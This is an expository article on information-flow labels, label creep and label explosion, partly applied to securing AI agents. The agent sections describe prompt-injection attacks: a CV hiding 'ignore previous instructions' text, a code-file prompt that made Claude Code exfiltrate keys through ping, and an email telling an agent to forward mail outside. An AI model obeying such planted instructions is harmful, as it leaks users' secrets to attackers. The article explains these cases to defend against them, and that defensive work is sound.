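# Label creep and label explosion in information-flow systems

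## How security labels follow data

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with what happens to data after a program reads it. The system attaches a label to data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or how far to trust its origin (integrity), and passes that label on to everything programs compute from the data. When a result is about to leave, the system compares its label with the destination and blocks the transfer if the two do not fit. The theory took shape in the 1970s, when the standard example was a military computer holding files of several classifications. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads from many places and acts on what it finds. Its long-standing weakness is that labels accumulate. They become so restrictive that a computation can do little useful work (label creep), or they grow in number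 and size until they are hard to handle or name every source at once (label explosion).

### Permission to read and control over use

Computers mostly protect data by access control. A file carries a list of the people or programs that may open it, and the operating system checks the list at each attempt. Once the file is open, the list has no further effect. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) write in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation. A program allowed to open a payroll file can then paste the figures into an email, through a bug or on purpose. An administrator could try to reserve the permission for programs that will never do so, but access control provides no way to identify them. Similarly, encryption protects data as it crosses a network, but only until the recipient decrypts it.

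*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives the example of Bob, who prepares his tax return with a program called WebTax but does not trust it with his income figures. Under access control, Bob can either withhold the figures and get no tax form, or hand them over and risk a leak, unless he inspects the code himself. With labels, he can hand them over because his label stays on the figures and on anything WebTax derives from them, and the network connection accepts only unlabeled data.

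### The lattice of labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave labels the mathematical form that most later systems use. The model consists of a set of labels (which Denning calls "security classes"), a relation that fixes where data with a given label may flow, and a rule for labelling the result when a program combines pieces of data. Data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂ only if ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂.

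Denning derived the properties of this relation from what programs do. Every label must permit flow to itself, since the assignment a := a moves nothing. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it must also be allowed to copy a directly to c, or the rules would be inconsistent. If data may flow in both directions between two labels, one of them is redundant. These properties make the relation a partial order. It is only partial because some labels cannot be ordered. For example, "medical" and "criminal record" can both be labels without either being more restrictive than the other.

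When a program combines two values, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the two. Denning argues that the label of a + b must be at least as restrictive as the labels of a and b, because if c := a + b were legal while c := a was not, a program could set b to zero and move a into c. Denning also argues that the label need not be any more restrictive than the join. If a and b may each flow to c separately, a program can copy both there and combine them, so a label that barred the combination from c would achieve nothing.

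A finite set of labels with these properties forms a lattice, which also has a lowest label (the data may go anywhere) and a highest one (the data may go nowhere else). This structure makes it possible to check a long computation one step at a time, because the whole sequence respects the order if each step does.

### Common kinds of label

The smallest useful lattice has two labels. For confidentiality these are public and secret, with public ⊑ secret, and anything that mixes public with secret data is secret. For integrity they are trusted and untrusted, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted is the higher label because data with a higher label can be used in fewer ways. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba, writing in the 1970s, with observing that integrity mirrors confidentiality: confidentiality requires that secrets not reach the wrong destinations, and integrity requires that sensitive operations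 not take input from the wrong sources.

Two levels are too coarse for an office in which every document has its own audience. A label can instead be the set of people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work through the case of two documents, one open to {A, B, C} and the other to {B, C, D}. Whoever reads a text derived from both learns something about both, so only people on both lists qualify:

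{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A drops out because A cannot read the second document, and D drops out because D cannot read the first. A smaller set of readers is more restrictive, so the highest label is the empty set, which means nobody may read the data. Integrity labels can likewise list everyone who may have written to the data. Their join is the union, because each possible author of an input is a possible author of the result.

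| The label records | Lowest label | Highest label | Join | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy, in two levels | public | secret | the higher of the two | public ⊔ secret = secret |
| trust, in two levels | trusted | untrusted | the higher of the two | trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted |
| permitted readers | everyone | no one | intersection | {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C} |
| possible writers | no one | everyone | union | {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D} |

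Most systems protect both confidentiality and integrity, using pairs of labels that they compare and join component by component. The pairs form the product of the two lattices, which has four labels if each lattice has two levels. For example, a search of a company database returns secret, trusted data, and a search of the open web returns public, untrusted data. Neither label is more restrictive than the other, but data that combines the results of these two ordinary searches gets their join, (secret, untrusted), which is the highest label in the product.

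Some papers reverse the usual order of labels. *APPA* (2026) describes a control system for AI agents, also called APPA, in which each label pairs a reader set with a trust level. It places "trusted" above "suspicious", so it combines labels by the meet, or greatest lower bound, and gets the same result that others get with the join.

### From source to sink

Labelled data enters a system at a *source* and is checked at a *sink*. In Myers and Liskov's model, sources and sinks are input and output channels. A value takes the label of the channel it enters through and can leave only through a channel whose label is at least as restrictive as its own. This works only if each output channel's label reflects who can actually read its output. If a whole department can pick up pages from a printer, the printer's label has to list the whole department. Some labels, such as users' clearances, must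 also stay fixed. Denning noted that if users' clearances rose to match the files they opened, an unclassified user could obtain a top secret clearance by opening top secret files.

Between source and sink, the system must label each new piece of data. The default is *conservative propagation*, in which every output receives the join of the labels of all inputs, whether or not the computation used them. If z comes from x and y, then ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this an over-approximation, which errs on the side of safety. In a conventional program, an analyst can often be more precise by following individual variables. A language model, however, mixes everything it receives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats precise propagation through such a model as an open problem and the combined label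 of all the inputs as the only safe assumption for now.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can also leak without any copying. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := c". When the assignment runs, it copies c into b, which is an *explicit* flow. The statement also creates an *implicit* flow from a to b, because anyone who sees whether b has changed learns something about a. This flow exists even when the condition is false and the assignment doesn't run.

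A system that updates labels only when an assignment happens will miss some of these flows. Denning shows this with a program by Fenton, in which a is secret while b and c start out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the system correctly joins in the label of the controlling condition at each assignment. If a is true, the first test fails and c stays false and public. The second test then succeeds on a public condition, so b becomes true with a public label. If a is false, c becomes true and its label rises to secret, so the second test fails and b stays false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a, under a public label. The leak occurs because skipping the assignment to c when a is true leaves c's label public. Denning's remedy was for the compiler to insert an instruction that raises c's label after the first test, whatever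 the result.

*Noninterference* is the property that rules out both kinds of flow. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second sees. Formally, deleting the first group's commands from any command history w must not change the output that any user in the second group gets. The equivalent test for a single program is whether an outsider could tell apart two runs with the same public input but different secrets.

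Few practical systems go that far. In their agent system FIDES, Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which keeps secret values from passing directly into public places but does not cover what an observer can infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. They chose it because full noninterference would, in effect, forbid an agent to write anything public after it had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for agent programs, objects that leaks through control can be made efficient and that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. That fairly describes a language model, in which the text under analysis can also determine the next step. Explicit secrecy is probably adequate against an attacker who wants a document emailed out, but it offers much less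 protection against one who can watch and influence a long series of tool calls.

Strict enforcement of either kind would also stop some releases that everyone wants. In WebTax, the finished form derives from Bob's figures and Preparer's database, so its label allows neither Bob nor Preparer to read it. Bob cannot read his own tax return until Preparer lifts its restriction from the form. Such an authorised relaxation of a confidentiality label is called *declassification*. The counterpart for integrity is *endorsement*, an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. Labels alone cannot determine who may make these decisions or on what grounds.

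### Agents, contexts and prompt injection

An AI *agent* is a system in which a language model carries out a task for a user by choosing actions and seeing their results. The model only produces text. To act, it outputs a *tool call*, a structured request such as "send this message to that address", and the surrounding software decides whether to execute it. In the usual loop, as Costa and colleagues describe it, the software gives the model the conversation so far, executes the tool call that the model returns, appends the result to the conversation and repeats until the model produces a final answer. All the text that the model receives for its next output is its *context*. The part of the agent that decides which tool to call next is the *planner*. According to *SPA* (2026), the planner's context in FIDES has its own label, which combines the labels of everything the planner has been shown.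 This label has a confidentiality component and an integrity component.

The integrity component matters because of *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of an applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruitment model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has access to the system. Databases solved a comparable problem by separating commands from data. A language model has no such boundary, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. The article recommends limiting what the system can do,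 and endorses a rule of thumb that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. Integrity labels can enforce that rule automatically.

A real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also shows why permissions fall short. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a harmless-looking network command, with the keys embedded in the address. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ping was on the list of exceptions. The agent therefore had permission for each step, and the keys left the machine. A label on the keys would have followed them into the address, but it would have helped only if the designers had recognised ping as a sink. They had already missed that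 risk when they exempted ping from approval.

Kolluri and colleagues set out two policies for checking tool calls. *Trusted action* allows a call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. *Permitted flow* allows a call that sends data out if every recipient may read that data. A call to a tool that sends messages must satisfy at least one of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's latest message to an outside address. Once the planner has read that email, its context is untrusted, so the forwarding call fails trusted action. It also fails permitted flow, because the outside address is not among the permitted readers of the user's mail. The software therefore blocks the call even if the model follows the stranger's instruction. The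 call that sends the summary passes the same check only if the manager may read every email in the context, including any that contributed nothing to the summary.

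## Label creep: why labels only become more restrictive

Each email added to the agent's context can shorten the list of people who may receive the summary but never lengthen it, because a join is never less restrictive than the labels that go into it. *Label creep* is this build-up of restrictive labels until a computation can do little useful work. The term applies only when the accumulated labels block something that somebody wanted to do, so it doesn't cover a file that starts secret and stays secret, or a label that rises on data nobody meant to send.

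Authors use the term "label creep" for different parts of this process. Sabelfeld and Myers apply it to the steady rise in labels. Stefan, Russo and colleagues, in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, apply it to the end point, at which the computation can no longer have any useful side effect, such as writing a file or sending a message. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply it to both the rise of labels as they spread through a system of agents and the system's gradual loss of usefulness.

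Let K(L) be the set of sinks to which data labelled L may flow. If L′ is at least as restrictive as L, then K(L′) is a subset of K(L). Label creep can be defined more exactly as the shrinking of K(L) as labels accumulate, and it does harm once K(L) no longer includes a sink that the task needs.

### The term and its history

Sabelfeld and Myers use the term in their 2003 survey, in a passage on systems that compute labels while a program runs. They write that the effect "is known as" label creep, so the name was already in use.

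Implicit flows can leak a secret even when the program skips an assignment. A run-time system can stay safe by labeling the running program secret from the moment it tests a secret value, but lowering that label later may reopen the leak. A checker that examines the program in advance can verify both branches of the test and then return to the earlier label, because the next statement runs whatever the secret is.

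Labels on stored data creep as well. Sabelfeld and Myers state that when a program overwrites a variable with a value of different sensitivity, the system must apply the more restrictive of the two labels. Denning's 1982 textbook, *Cryptography and Data Security*, takes a less strict view, with this example:

```
y := x
z := y
y := 0
```

After the first line, y needs a label at least as restrictive as that of x. After the last line, y contains no information about x, so its label can safely be lowered. This is safe because the program overwrites y in every run. If the overwriting depended on a secret, the lower label would reveal the secret, and a system that observes only a single run can't easily distinguish the two cases. Never lowering labels is therefore a safe default, though secure information flow does not strictly require it.

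This exception is of little use to an AI agent, because new text is added to its context without replacing the old. Even if the software deletes a secret document from the context, the messages the model wrote after reading it remain.

Labels that only become more restrictive predate the term "label creep". Denning's 1976 paper already had a category for systems whose labels never decrease, including the ADEPT time-sharing system of the late 1960s and Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor. In Rotenberg's design, a process's label is the join of the labels of everything it has read, and when the process writes to a file, the file's label becomes the join of its current label and the process's label. These two rules spread labels between programs. For example, if a process that has read a secret file adds a line to a shared log, the log becomes secret, and so does every process that later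 reads it. Denning also pointed out that when a file's label rises above a user's clearance, the user can no longer see the file, and its disappearance can itself convey information.

Sabelfeld and Myers concluded that label creep makes run-time labelling "too restrictive to be generally useful". They cited Denning's textbook for this, not measurements, and their survey was mainly about the rival approach of checking programs in advance. Stefan and colleagues, who built a run-time system with measures against creep, argue that run-time checking is less restrictive because it stops only a run that is about to break the policy, while a check in advance may reject a whole program for one insecure line that never executes.

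### Deriving the rise

Suppose a computation starts with label L₀ and reads n pieces of data with labels a₁ to aₙ. Under conservative propagation, each read updates the label by a join:

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ ⊔ aᵢ

Substituting each step into the next gives

Lₙ = L₀ ⊔ a₁ ⊔ a₂ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ

The final label is the join of the starting label and the labels of everything read, so it doesn't depend on the order of the reads or on whether a source is read twice. A join is at least as restrictive as each of its parts, so Lᵢ₋₁ ⊑ Lᵢ at every step and the label never becomes less restrictive. It stays the same if the label of the source being read, aᵢ, satisfies aᵢ ⊑ Lᵢ₋₁, and otherwise it becomes more restrictive.

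In a finite lattice these rises must come to an end. Take labels that pair a set of permitted readers R, drawn from a set of users U, with a trust level t from an ordered set T. Rank the trust levels from 0 for the least trusted to |T| − 1 for the most trusted, and define

φ = |R| + rank(t)

Every strict rise removes at least one reader or lowers the trust by at least one level, so φ drops by at least 1. φ starts no higher than |U| + |T| − 1 and cannot go below zero, so the label can rise at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. *APPA* proves the same bound, using the reverse order. With five users and two trust levels, the limit is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. To reach it, an agent would have to read five documents that each exclude one more person and, separately, an untrusted page that everyone may read. With only two labels, public and secret, the limit is 1, and reading a single secret document reaches it.

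The bound limits how many times an agent's label can rise, regardless of how many documents the agent reads. Creep depends more on how much the sources' labels differ than on the number of sources. An agent can read a thousand public, trusted documents without its label rising, and then a single file can remove several permitted readers from the label at once. The label also does not have to reach the top of the lattice. If the same ten people may read everything in a finance team's archive, the label of an agent that works only there settles at those ten readers.

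### Four documents and five people

Suppose an agent serves five people, A to E, and reads four documents in turn. Each document in the table also has a single author, so that the table can show how an integrity label, which lists everyone who may have written to the data, changes alongside the confidentiality label.

| Document | Who may read it | Who wrote it | Permitted readers of the result | Possible writers behind the result |
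|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | {A, B, C, D, E} | no one |
| first | {A, B, C} | A | {A, B, C} | {A} |
| second | {B, C, D} | B | {B, C} | {A, B} |
| third | {C, D, E} | D | {C} | {A, B, D} |
| fourth | {A, E} | E | no one | {A, B, D, E} |

After the agent reads the fourth document, nobody may read the result, even though each document has at least two permitted readers and each person may open at least two of the four. The order of the reads affects only how soon the list of permitted readers becomes empty. If the agent reads the second document and then the fourth, the list is empty after two reads, because {B, C, D} and {A, E} have no one in common.

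An agent that opens documents with one person's permissions never ends up with an empty reader list, because that person is on every document's list. The agent in the example must be a shared service with wider access, since none of the five people could open all four documents. A personal agent's label can shrink until only its user is left, who can read the result but cannot have the agent send it to anyone else.

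As the context takes in more documents, the integrity label's list of possible writers grows, while the confidentiality label's list of permitted readers shrinks. If a payment tool accepts a call only when A and B are the only possible writers behind it, the call passes after the second document and fails from the third onwards. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, and D is untrusted, the third document makes the whole context untrusted. Confidentiality creep ends with data that no one is allowed to read, and integrity creep ends with data that anyone could have written, which no tool that requires trusted input should act on.

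Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity, unlike confidentiality, without any outside contact, by computing something incorrectly. An integrity label records where data came from, so the label "trusted" does not mean that the data is correct. If a model misreads a trusted spreadsheet, its answer gets the same label as a correct answer would.

### Why reading more cannot clear a blocked release

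Suppose an agent tries to send data labelled L to a sink labelled s, and the check fails because L ⊑ s does not hold. The agent then reads something labelled a and tries again with the new label L′ = L ⊔ a. The check must fail again, because L ⊑ L′, so L′ ⊑ s would imply L ⊑ s. The send therefore stays blocked however much the agent reads. The same holds under the two policies of Kolluri and colleagues, where a message needs to pass either trusted action or permitted flow, because further reading cannot make either test succeed once it has failed.

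People establish trust differently. Someone who receives new bank details from a stranger can check them against the company's own supplier register and rely on them if they match. An agent can make the same comparison, but its context remains untrusted because the stranger's email is still one of the inputs. The join cannot represent that one source confirmed another.

The proof assumes that the labels of the sink and of the data already read stay fixed, and that the rule depends only on labels. These assumptions can fail, because an owner can add a reader to a document, and a rule such as "a manager must approve first" can be met later. An agent can also pass the check by sending its message before it opens the restrictive file, though it would fail the same check afterwards. If a message is blocked and the permissions don't change, reading more data won't unblock it, and the system needs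 another remedy, such as an authorised exception or a separate context for the restrictive data.

### Warranted and spurious labels

A label is *warranted* if the output depends on the labelled source, and *spurious* otherwise. Conservative propagation attaches both kinds without distinguishing them, so a blocked call may be what the policy intended or may be needless.

Denning's textbook describes the same gap by distinguishing secure mechanisms from precise ones. A mechanism is *secure* if every flow it permits is authorised, and *precise* if it also permits every authorised flow. Security alone is easy to achieve, since a mechanism that blocks everything is secure. For example, if a policy allows flows from k to y but not from x to y, a system that joins the labels of k and x will always block the assignment y := k × x. When k is 0, however, y is 0 whatever the value of x, so y does not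 need x's label and blocking the assignment protects nothing.

To block only real flows, a mechanism would need information about programs that no general method can compute. Denning gives the statement "if f(n) halts then y := x else y := 0", where x must not flow into y. Determining whether x reaches y requires determining whether f(n) halts, which is the halting problem. Denning also cites a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can be both secure and precise in general. Better tracking can therefore reduce the number of spurious labels, but some will remain in any secure system that handles arbitrary programs.

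Most spurious labels arise because the system cannot track how data flows inside the unit it labels. Denning's example is a process that reads both confidential and public files. The operating system cannot tell which inputs went into which output, so it must treat everything the process writes as confidential, including results computed only from the public files. The same problem arises with a language model's context.

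Whether a label is spurious or warranted determines which remedies can work. To remove spurious labels, the system needs better information about what an output depends on, which it can get by labeling smaller units of data, keeping unrelated material in separate contexts, or estimating which inputs shaped the output. Better tracking doesn't help with a warranted label, because even a perfect tracker would attach it. Either someone with the authority to do so must relax the label, or the system must rearrange the task so that the output no longer depends on the source. Asking a person to approve the release of data with a spurious label wastes that person's attention, while removing a warranted label as if it were spurious leaks the data or lets an attacker's text through.

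Gregory and colleagues measured a related split in a simulation of agent teams that used no language model. The simulation had two labels, conservative joins and no declassification. Each task was a random network of tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. They measured loss as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. In the baseline, every pair of agents that needed to exchange data had a direct link, and any loss above this counted as excess. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, the excess was about 5 percentage points when all messages went through a central hub, 4 in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. The hub takes on the label of any sensitive message it forwards, then passes this label on with its later messages, including those to agents that never needed the data.

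Much of that excess is probably spurious, but the baseline also includes spurious labels because it uses conservative joins. An agent that has handled one sensitive result keeps the label when it moves on to unrelated work. The excess therefore measures how much labeling a better arrangement of the agents could avoid, and leaves out the spurious labels that arise within each agent. The loss figures also count every call made under a sensitive label, even if a real policy would have allowed it.

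### Hard cases

Suppose an agent reads five project reports and a personnel file, then writes a summary that contains nothing from the personnel file. The text alone cannot show whether the file's label on the summary is spurious, because an omission can also reveal information. If the file had said that the project leader was about to resign, the agent might have mentioned it, so a reader who knows that the agent saw the file can take the omission as a sign that it contained no such news. As Sabelfeld and Myers put it, confidentiality is a property of all the paths a program could take, not of a single one.

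On this strict reading, the label is spurious only if the summary would have been the same whatever the file contained. Hardly any text in a language model's context would meet this condition, since almost any change to it can shift the probabilities of the next word. On a looser reading, the label is spurious if the file made no appreciable difference in this particular run. A system can try to estimate that, but it gives up the strict guarantee.

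In the integrity version of the example, the model reads a stranger's web page instead of the personnel file, and the page turns out to be harmless and irrelevant. The untrusted label is spurious on the loose reading, because the page did not affect the summary, but warranted on the strict reading, because the stranger could have written an instruction that the model would have followed.

A count over secret records warrants its label because it changes when the records change, even though it names nobody. Denning's textbook contains a sample database of thirteen students, in which Jones is the only woman who studies biology. Anyone who knows this can ask how many women in biology have a grade point above 3.7. The answer is 1, which reveals that Jones's grade point is above 3.7. Totals can also reveal individual values. If two groups differ by one person, the difference between their total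 salaries is that person's salary.

A count usually reveals very little. Denning shows that an output of n bits can carry at most n bits of information about its inputs. A count over 1,000 records fits into 10 bits, which is on average at most a hundredth of a bit per record. The join does not depend on how much information flows, so the count gets the same label as the full set of records. Finer tracking would not change the label, because every record contributes to the count. Someone has to approve the count's release, after considering what recipients already know and what else they can ask. The same problem arises for integrity when an average rating is computed from a thousand reviews by strangers. Each stranger can move the average only slightly, but the average is as untrusted as any single review.

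Combining data can also make it more sensitive than any of its parts. Denning gives the example of the locations of all combat units, which together may reveal a plan of attack that no single location would. The join of the parts' labels is then not restrictive enough, so the policy needs a separate, higher label for the collection.

A company's results are confidential until they are published on Thursday morning. An agent reads them on Wednesday, and on Friday its notes still carry the confidential label. The label correctly records that the notes depend on the results, but the restriction no longer has a purpose because the results are public. Denning defines a flow from x to y as a reduction in the observer's uncertainty about x, so copying x into y causes no flow if the observer already knows x. Similarly, if a program encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same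 length that the observer does not know, the output depends on the message but reveals nothing about it.

Better tracking would not help in either case, because the system cannot work out from the data alone that the results are now public or that the key is still secret. An authorised person or a trusted program has to relax the label. The integrity equivalent is an unsigned notice that its supposed author later confirms, which removes the reason to distrust it without changing the text.

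Correcting the source's label does not automatically correct the labels of results the agent derived from it. In the example with five people, a result derived from two documents may go to {B, C}. If the first document then becomes public, the correct label is {B, C, D}, since only the second document still restricts the result. The system cannot compute this from {B, C}, because the join does not record which document excluded D. It would have to keep a list of each result's sources, which grows with each new source.

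## Label explosion: too many labels, or one label naming everything

A label that lists its sources keeps the information that a join of reader sets discards, but such lists can lead to *label explosion*. Authors use this term for two problems. The first is that the number of labels grows. If a label can be any combination of n independent marks, there are 2ⁿ possible labels, and the system has to store, compare and set rules for the ones it uses. The second is that labels no longer distinguish one output from another, because every output's label names every source.

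Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, use "label explosion" to mean that labels lose their meaning. They write that every piece of data ends up labelled "everything" because a language model's output has to take the labels of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term in the same way.

Label explosion is close to label creep, but either can occur without the other. Suppose an agent reads fifty public web pages, each from a different site, and its labels list the sites. Every output is then labeled with all fifty sites but may still go anywhere, so there is no creep. Yet the labels don't help anyone find out which site supplied a false figure. Creep can occur without explosion in a system whose only labels are public and secret. Such a system can block every message after the agent reads one secret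 file, although neither label names a source.

### How combinations multiply

Here, a label is a set of *tags*, which are independent marks such as "location" or "finance". Each tag is either present or absent, so 8 tags allow 256 labels, 16 allow 65,536 and 32 allow about 4.3 billion. A single run of a program uses far fewer, because each join creates at most one new label.

The resources that labels use depend on how the system stores them. It can store each label as a *bit vector*, with one bit for each tag, and join two labels with a single OR operation. The vector's length depends on the number of tags, regardless of which combinations occur. Alternatively, the system can number each combination that occurs and look up its tags in a table. The numbers stay short, but the system runs out of them if too many combinations occur.

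### Limits in real trackers

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) modifies the Android phone system to follow private data through third-party apps. It uses *taint tracking*, a form of information-flow tracking that passes tags along when a program copies or computes with data, but it ignores implicit flows. It stores the tags in a 32-bit vector next to each variable, so it can track 32 kinds of information, such as locations and contacts, in any combination. This doubles the space a program needs for local variables.

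To save memory, TaintDroid keeps only one label for a whole array. If an app stores an untagged value in the first slot and the user's location in the second, a later read of the first slot wrongly gets the location tag. With one label per array and a fixed limit of 32 tags, TaintDroid added about 14% to processor time in a demanding benchmark and 4.4% to memory use. The limit suited a phone, where the designers could list the sensitive sources in advance.

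DataFlowSanitizer, a tool from the LLVM compiler project, at first used numbers to represent combinations of tags. According to LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer Design Document*, the tool had to support more than 100 tags so that each of a program's data items could have its own. With hundreds or thousands of tags, a bit vector would have made every join slow. The designers instead gave each label a 16-bit number, using the same pool of numbers for single tags and combinations. When a program combined two values, the tool took a new number only if their labels differed, neither label included the other, and the combination had not come up before. The designers assumed that new numbers would rarely be needed because programs mostly copy data.

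The pool held 65,535 numbers, not counting the zero that marks unlabelled data. Sixteen tags have 65,535 non-empty combinations, so in the worst case the scheme could handle no more tags than a 16-bit vector. Comparing the bytes of an input with each other can exhaust the pool. An input of 362 bytes needs 362 labels for single bytes and 65,341 for pairs, or 65,703 in all. LLVM's test program *ExplodeDFSanLabelsTest.cpp* provokes this failure by passing every choice of four input bytes to a function that compares them.

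The label limit caused trouble for libFuzzer, an LLVM tool that looks for crashes by running a program on many altered inputs. It used DataFlowSanitizer (DFSan) to find out which input bytes each function depends on. Its older code requested a label for every byte and, if the run failed, split the input in half and tried again with each half. Serebryany (2019), in *[libFuzzer] simplify the DFT trace collection using the new faster DFSan mode*, replaced this with a method that tracks 16 bytes at a time and never runs out of labels. The new LLVM code runs the program once for each group of 16 bytes, so a 1,000-byte input takes 63 runs, and then joins the results.

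DataFlowSanitizer itself then moved to bit vectors. *[DFSan] Add efficient fast16labels instrumentation mode* (morehouse, 2020) added faster tracking for users who need at most 16 tags. A year later, *[PATCH] D103745* (Balatsouras, 2021) removed both that mode and the numbered one, leaving only 8 tags. In the discussion of that patch, Andrew (2021), another developer, explained that the numbered mode had not scaled to large programs, so the choice was between several runs with 8 tags and no run at all. Andrew added that the comparison was not quite fair, because the developers had also fixed memory leaks and other faults while making the 8-tag mode scale. So their experience doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer labels.

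In the same *[PATCH] D103745* discussion, Oh (2021) described the loss as a drop from 2¹⁶ labels to 8. The two figures aren't comparable because the larger one includes combinations, and 8 tags allow 256 combinations. Oh also asked whether a single run with N tags really takes more computation than N/8 runs with 8 tags each. For 64 tags, the eight smaller runs save processor time only if the single run takes more than eight times as long as one of them.

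| Tracker | How it stores a label | Tags it can track at once | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintDroid | 32-bit vector | 32 | 4 bytes for each variable or array |
| DataFlowSanitizer, numbered mode | 16-bit number | 16 in every combination, more if few combinations occur | 2 bytes for each byte of memory |
| DataFlowSanitizer, current mode | 8-bit vector | 8 | 1 byte for each byte of memory |

The current version of LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer Design Document* leaves it to users to keep track of which of the 8 tags they have used.

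An AI agent cannot get around a shortage of tags by repeating its work, because a second run might produce different text and would send the agent's messages again. But an agent's software can label whole messages, whereas DataFlowSanitizer labels every byte, so long labels add little overhead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. If the agent visited 200 sites, a bit vector would add 25 bytes to each message. The greater difficulties are writing rules for so many tags and keeping the labels informative.

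### Labels written as formulas

Sets of tags can't express every policy. In *Disjunction Category Labels*, Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2011) write labels as logical formulas over *principals*, the people or organisations with an interest in the data. Each label has a confidentiality formula, which specifies whose consent is needed to release the data, and an integrity formula, which specifies who created or endorsed it. Each formula consists of clauses joined by AND (∧), and each clause consists of principals' names joined by OR (∨). For example, if Bob files a joint tax return with Alice, the confidentiality formula Bob ∨ Alice lets either of them see the result. In Myers and Liskov's model, Bob would first have to create another principal to represent the couple.

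A formula can also preserve what an intersection of reader sets loses. Take the four documents from the example with five people, and suppose that any permitted reader of a document may consent to its release. Each document adds a clause to the confidentiality formula of the result:

(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C ∨ D) ∧ (C ∨ D ∨ E) ∧ (A ∨ E)

No single person satisfies all four clauses, just as no one belongs to all the reader sets. The formula also shows that A and C could release the result together, since A satisfies the first and last clauses and C satisfies the first three.

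The price is that labels get longer. The join puts AND between two confidentiality formulas, so their clauses add up. For integrity it uses OR, because the result may owe its content to either input. The system must then rewrite the result in the standard form, which can multiply the clauses. Suppose A and B both endorsed one input, and C and D both endorsed the other:

(A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D) = (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ D) ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ D)

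Joining two formulas with p and q clauses can produce p × q clauses. If an agent reads ten sources, each endorsed by a different pair of people, the integrity formula has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses of ten names each. A confidentiality formula built from the same ten pairs has only 20 clauses. *LIO.DCLabel*, the Hackage documentation for a library that implements these labels, notes that OR can be slow when its inputs contain many ANDs.

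Most labels should stay well below this worst case. If each source has only one endorsing principal, the integrity formula remains one clause and gains a name with each new principal. Overlap also shortens formulas, since A ∨ (A ∧ B) simplifies to A. Even so, formulas allow far more labels than sets do. Five principals give 32 possible sets but 7,581 different formulas of this kind.

### Dependency explosion in system logs

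Investigators of computer break-ins face the same loss of meaning, which they call *dependency explosion* or *dependence explosion*. Operating systems can keep a *provenance log*, a record of which process read or wrote which files and network connections. After an attack, an investigator follows this log backwards from the damage to its origin. A long-running process has usually read many inputs, and the log does not show which of them led to a particular output. The investigator must therefore treat each output as depending on everything the process had read before it.

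In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) measured label explosion in a staged attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, keeping the Firefox browser and a mail program open throughout. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the user downloaded and ran a program that opened a back door. The ordinary log linked Firefox to 225 network connections, any of which could have supplied the file. It also could not show which email contained the link.

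Timing was a poor way to identify the right connection because Firefox downloads several pages at once and a separate part of the program writes files, possibly much later. Firefox used 21 harmless connections between loading the malicious page and writing the file, and the connection closest in time to the write was to Google. Another existing method, which divides a program's run at each network read, made the graph smaller but lost the link back to the malicious email.

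Many long-running programs have a main loop that waits for an event, such as a click or an incoming request, handles it and waits again. All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined worked this way. Their system, BEEP, divides a program's run into units, one for each pass through the loop, and records when one unit leaves data in memory for another.

| Graph of the attack | Processes | Files | Connections | Links |
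|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Divided at network reads | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

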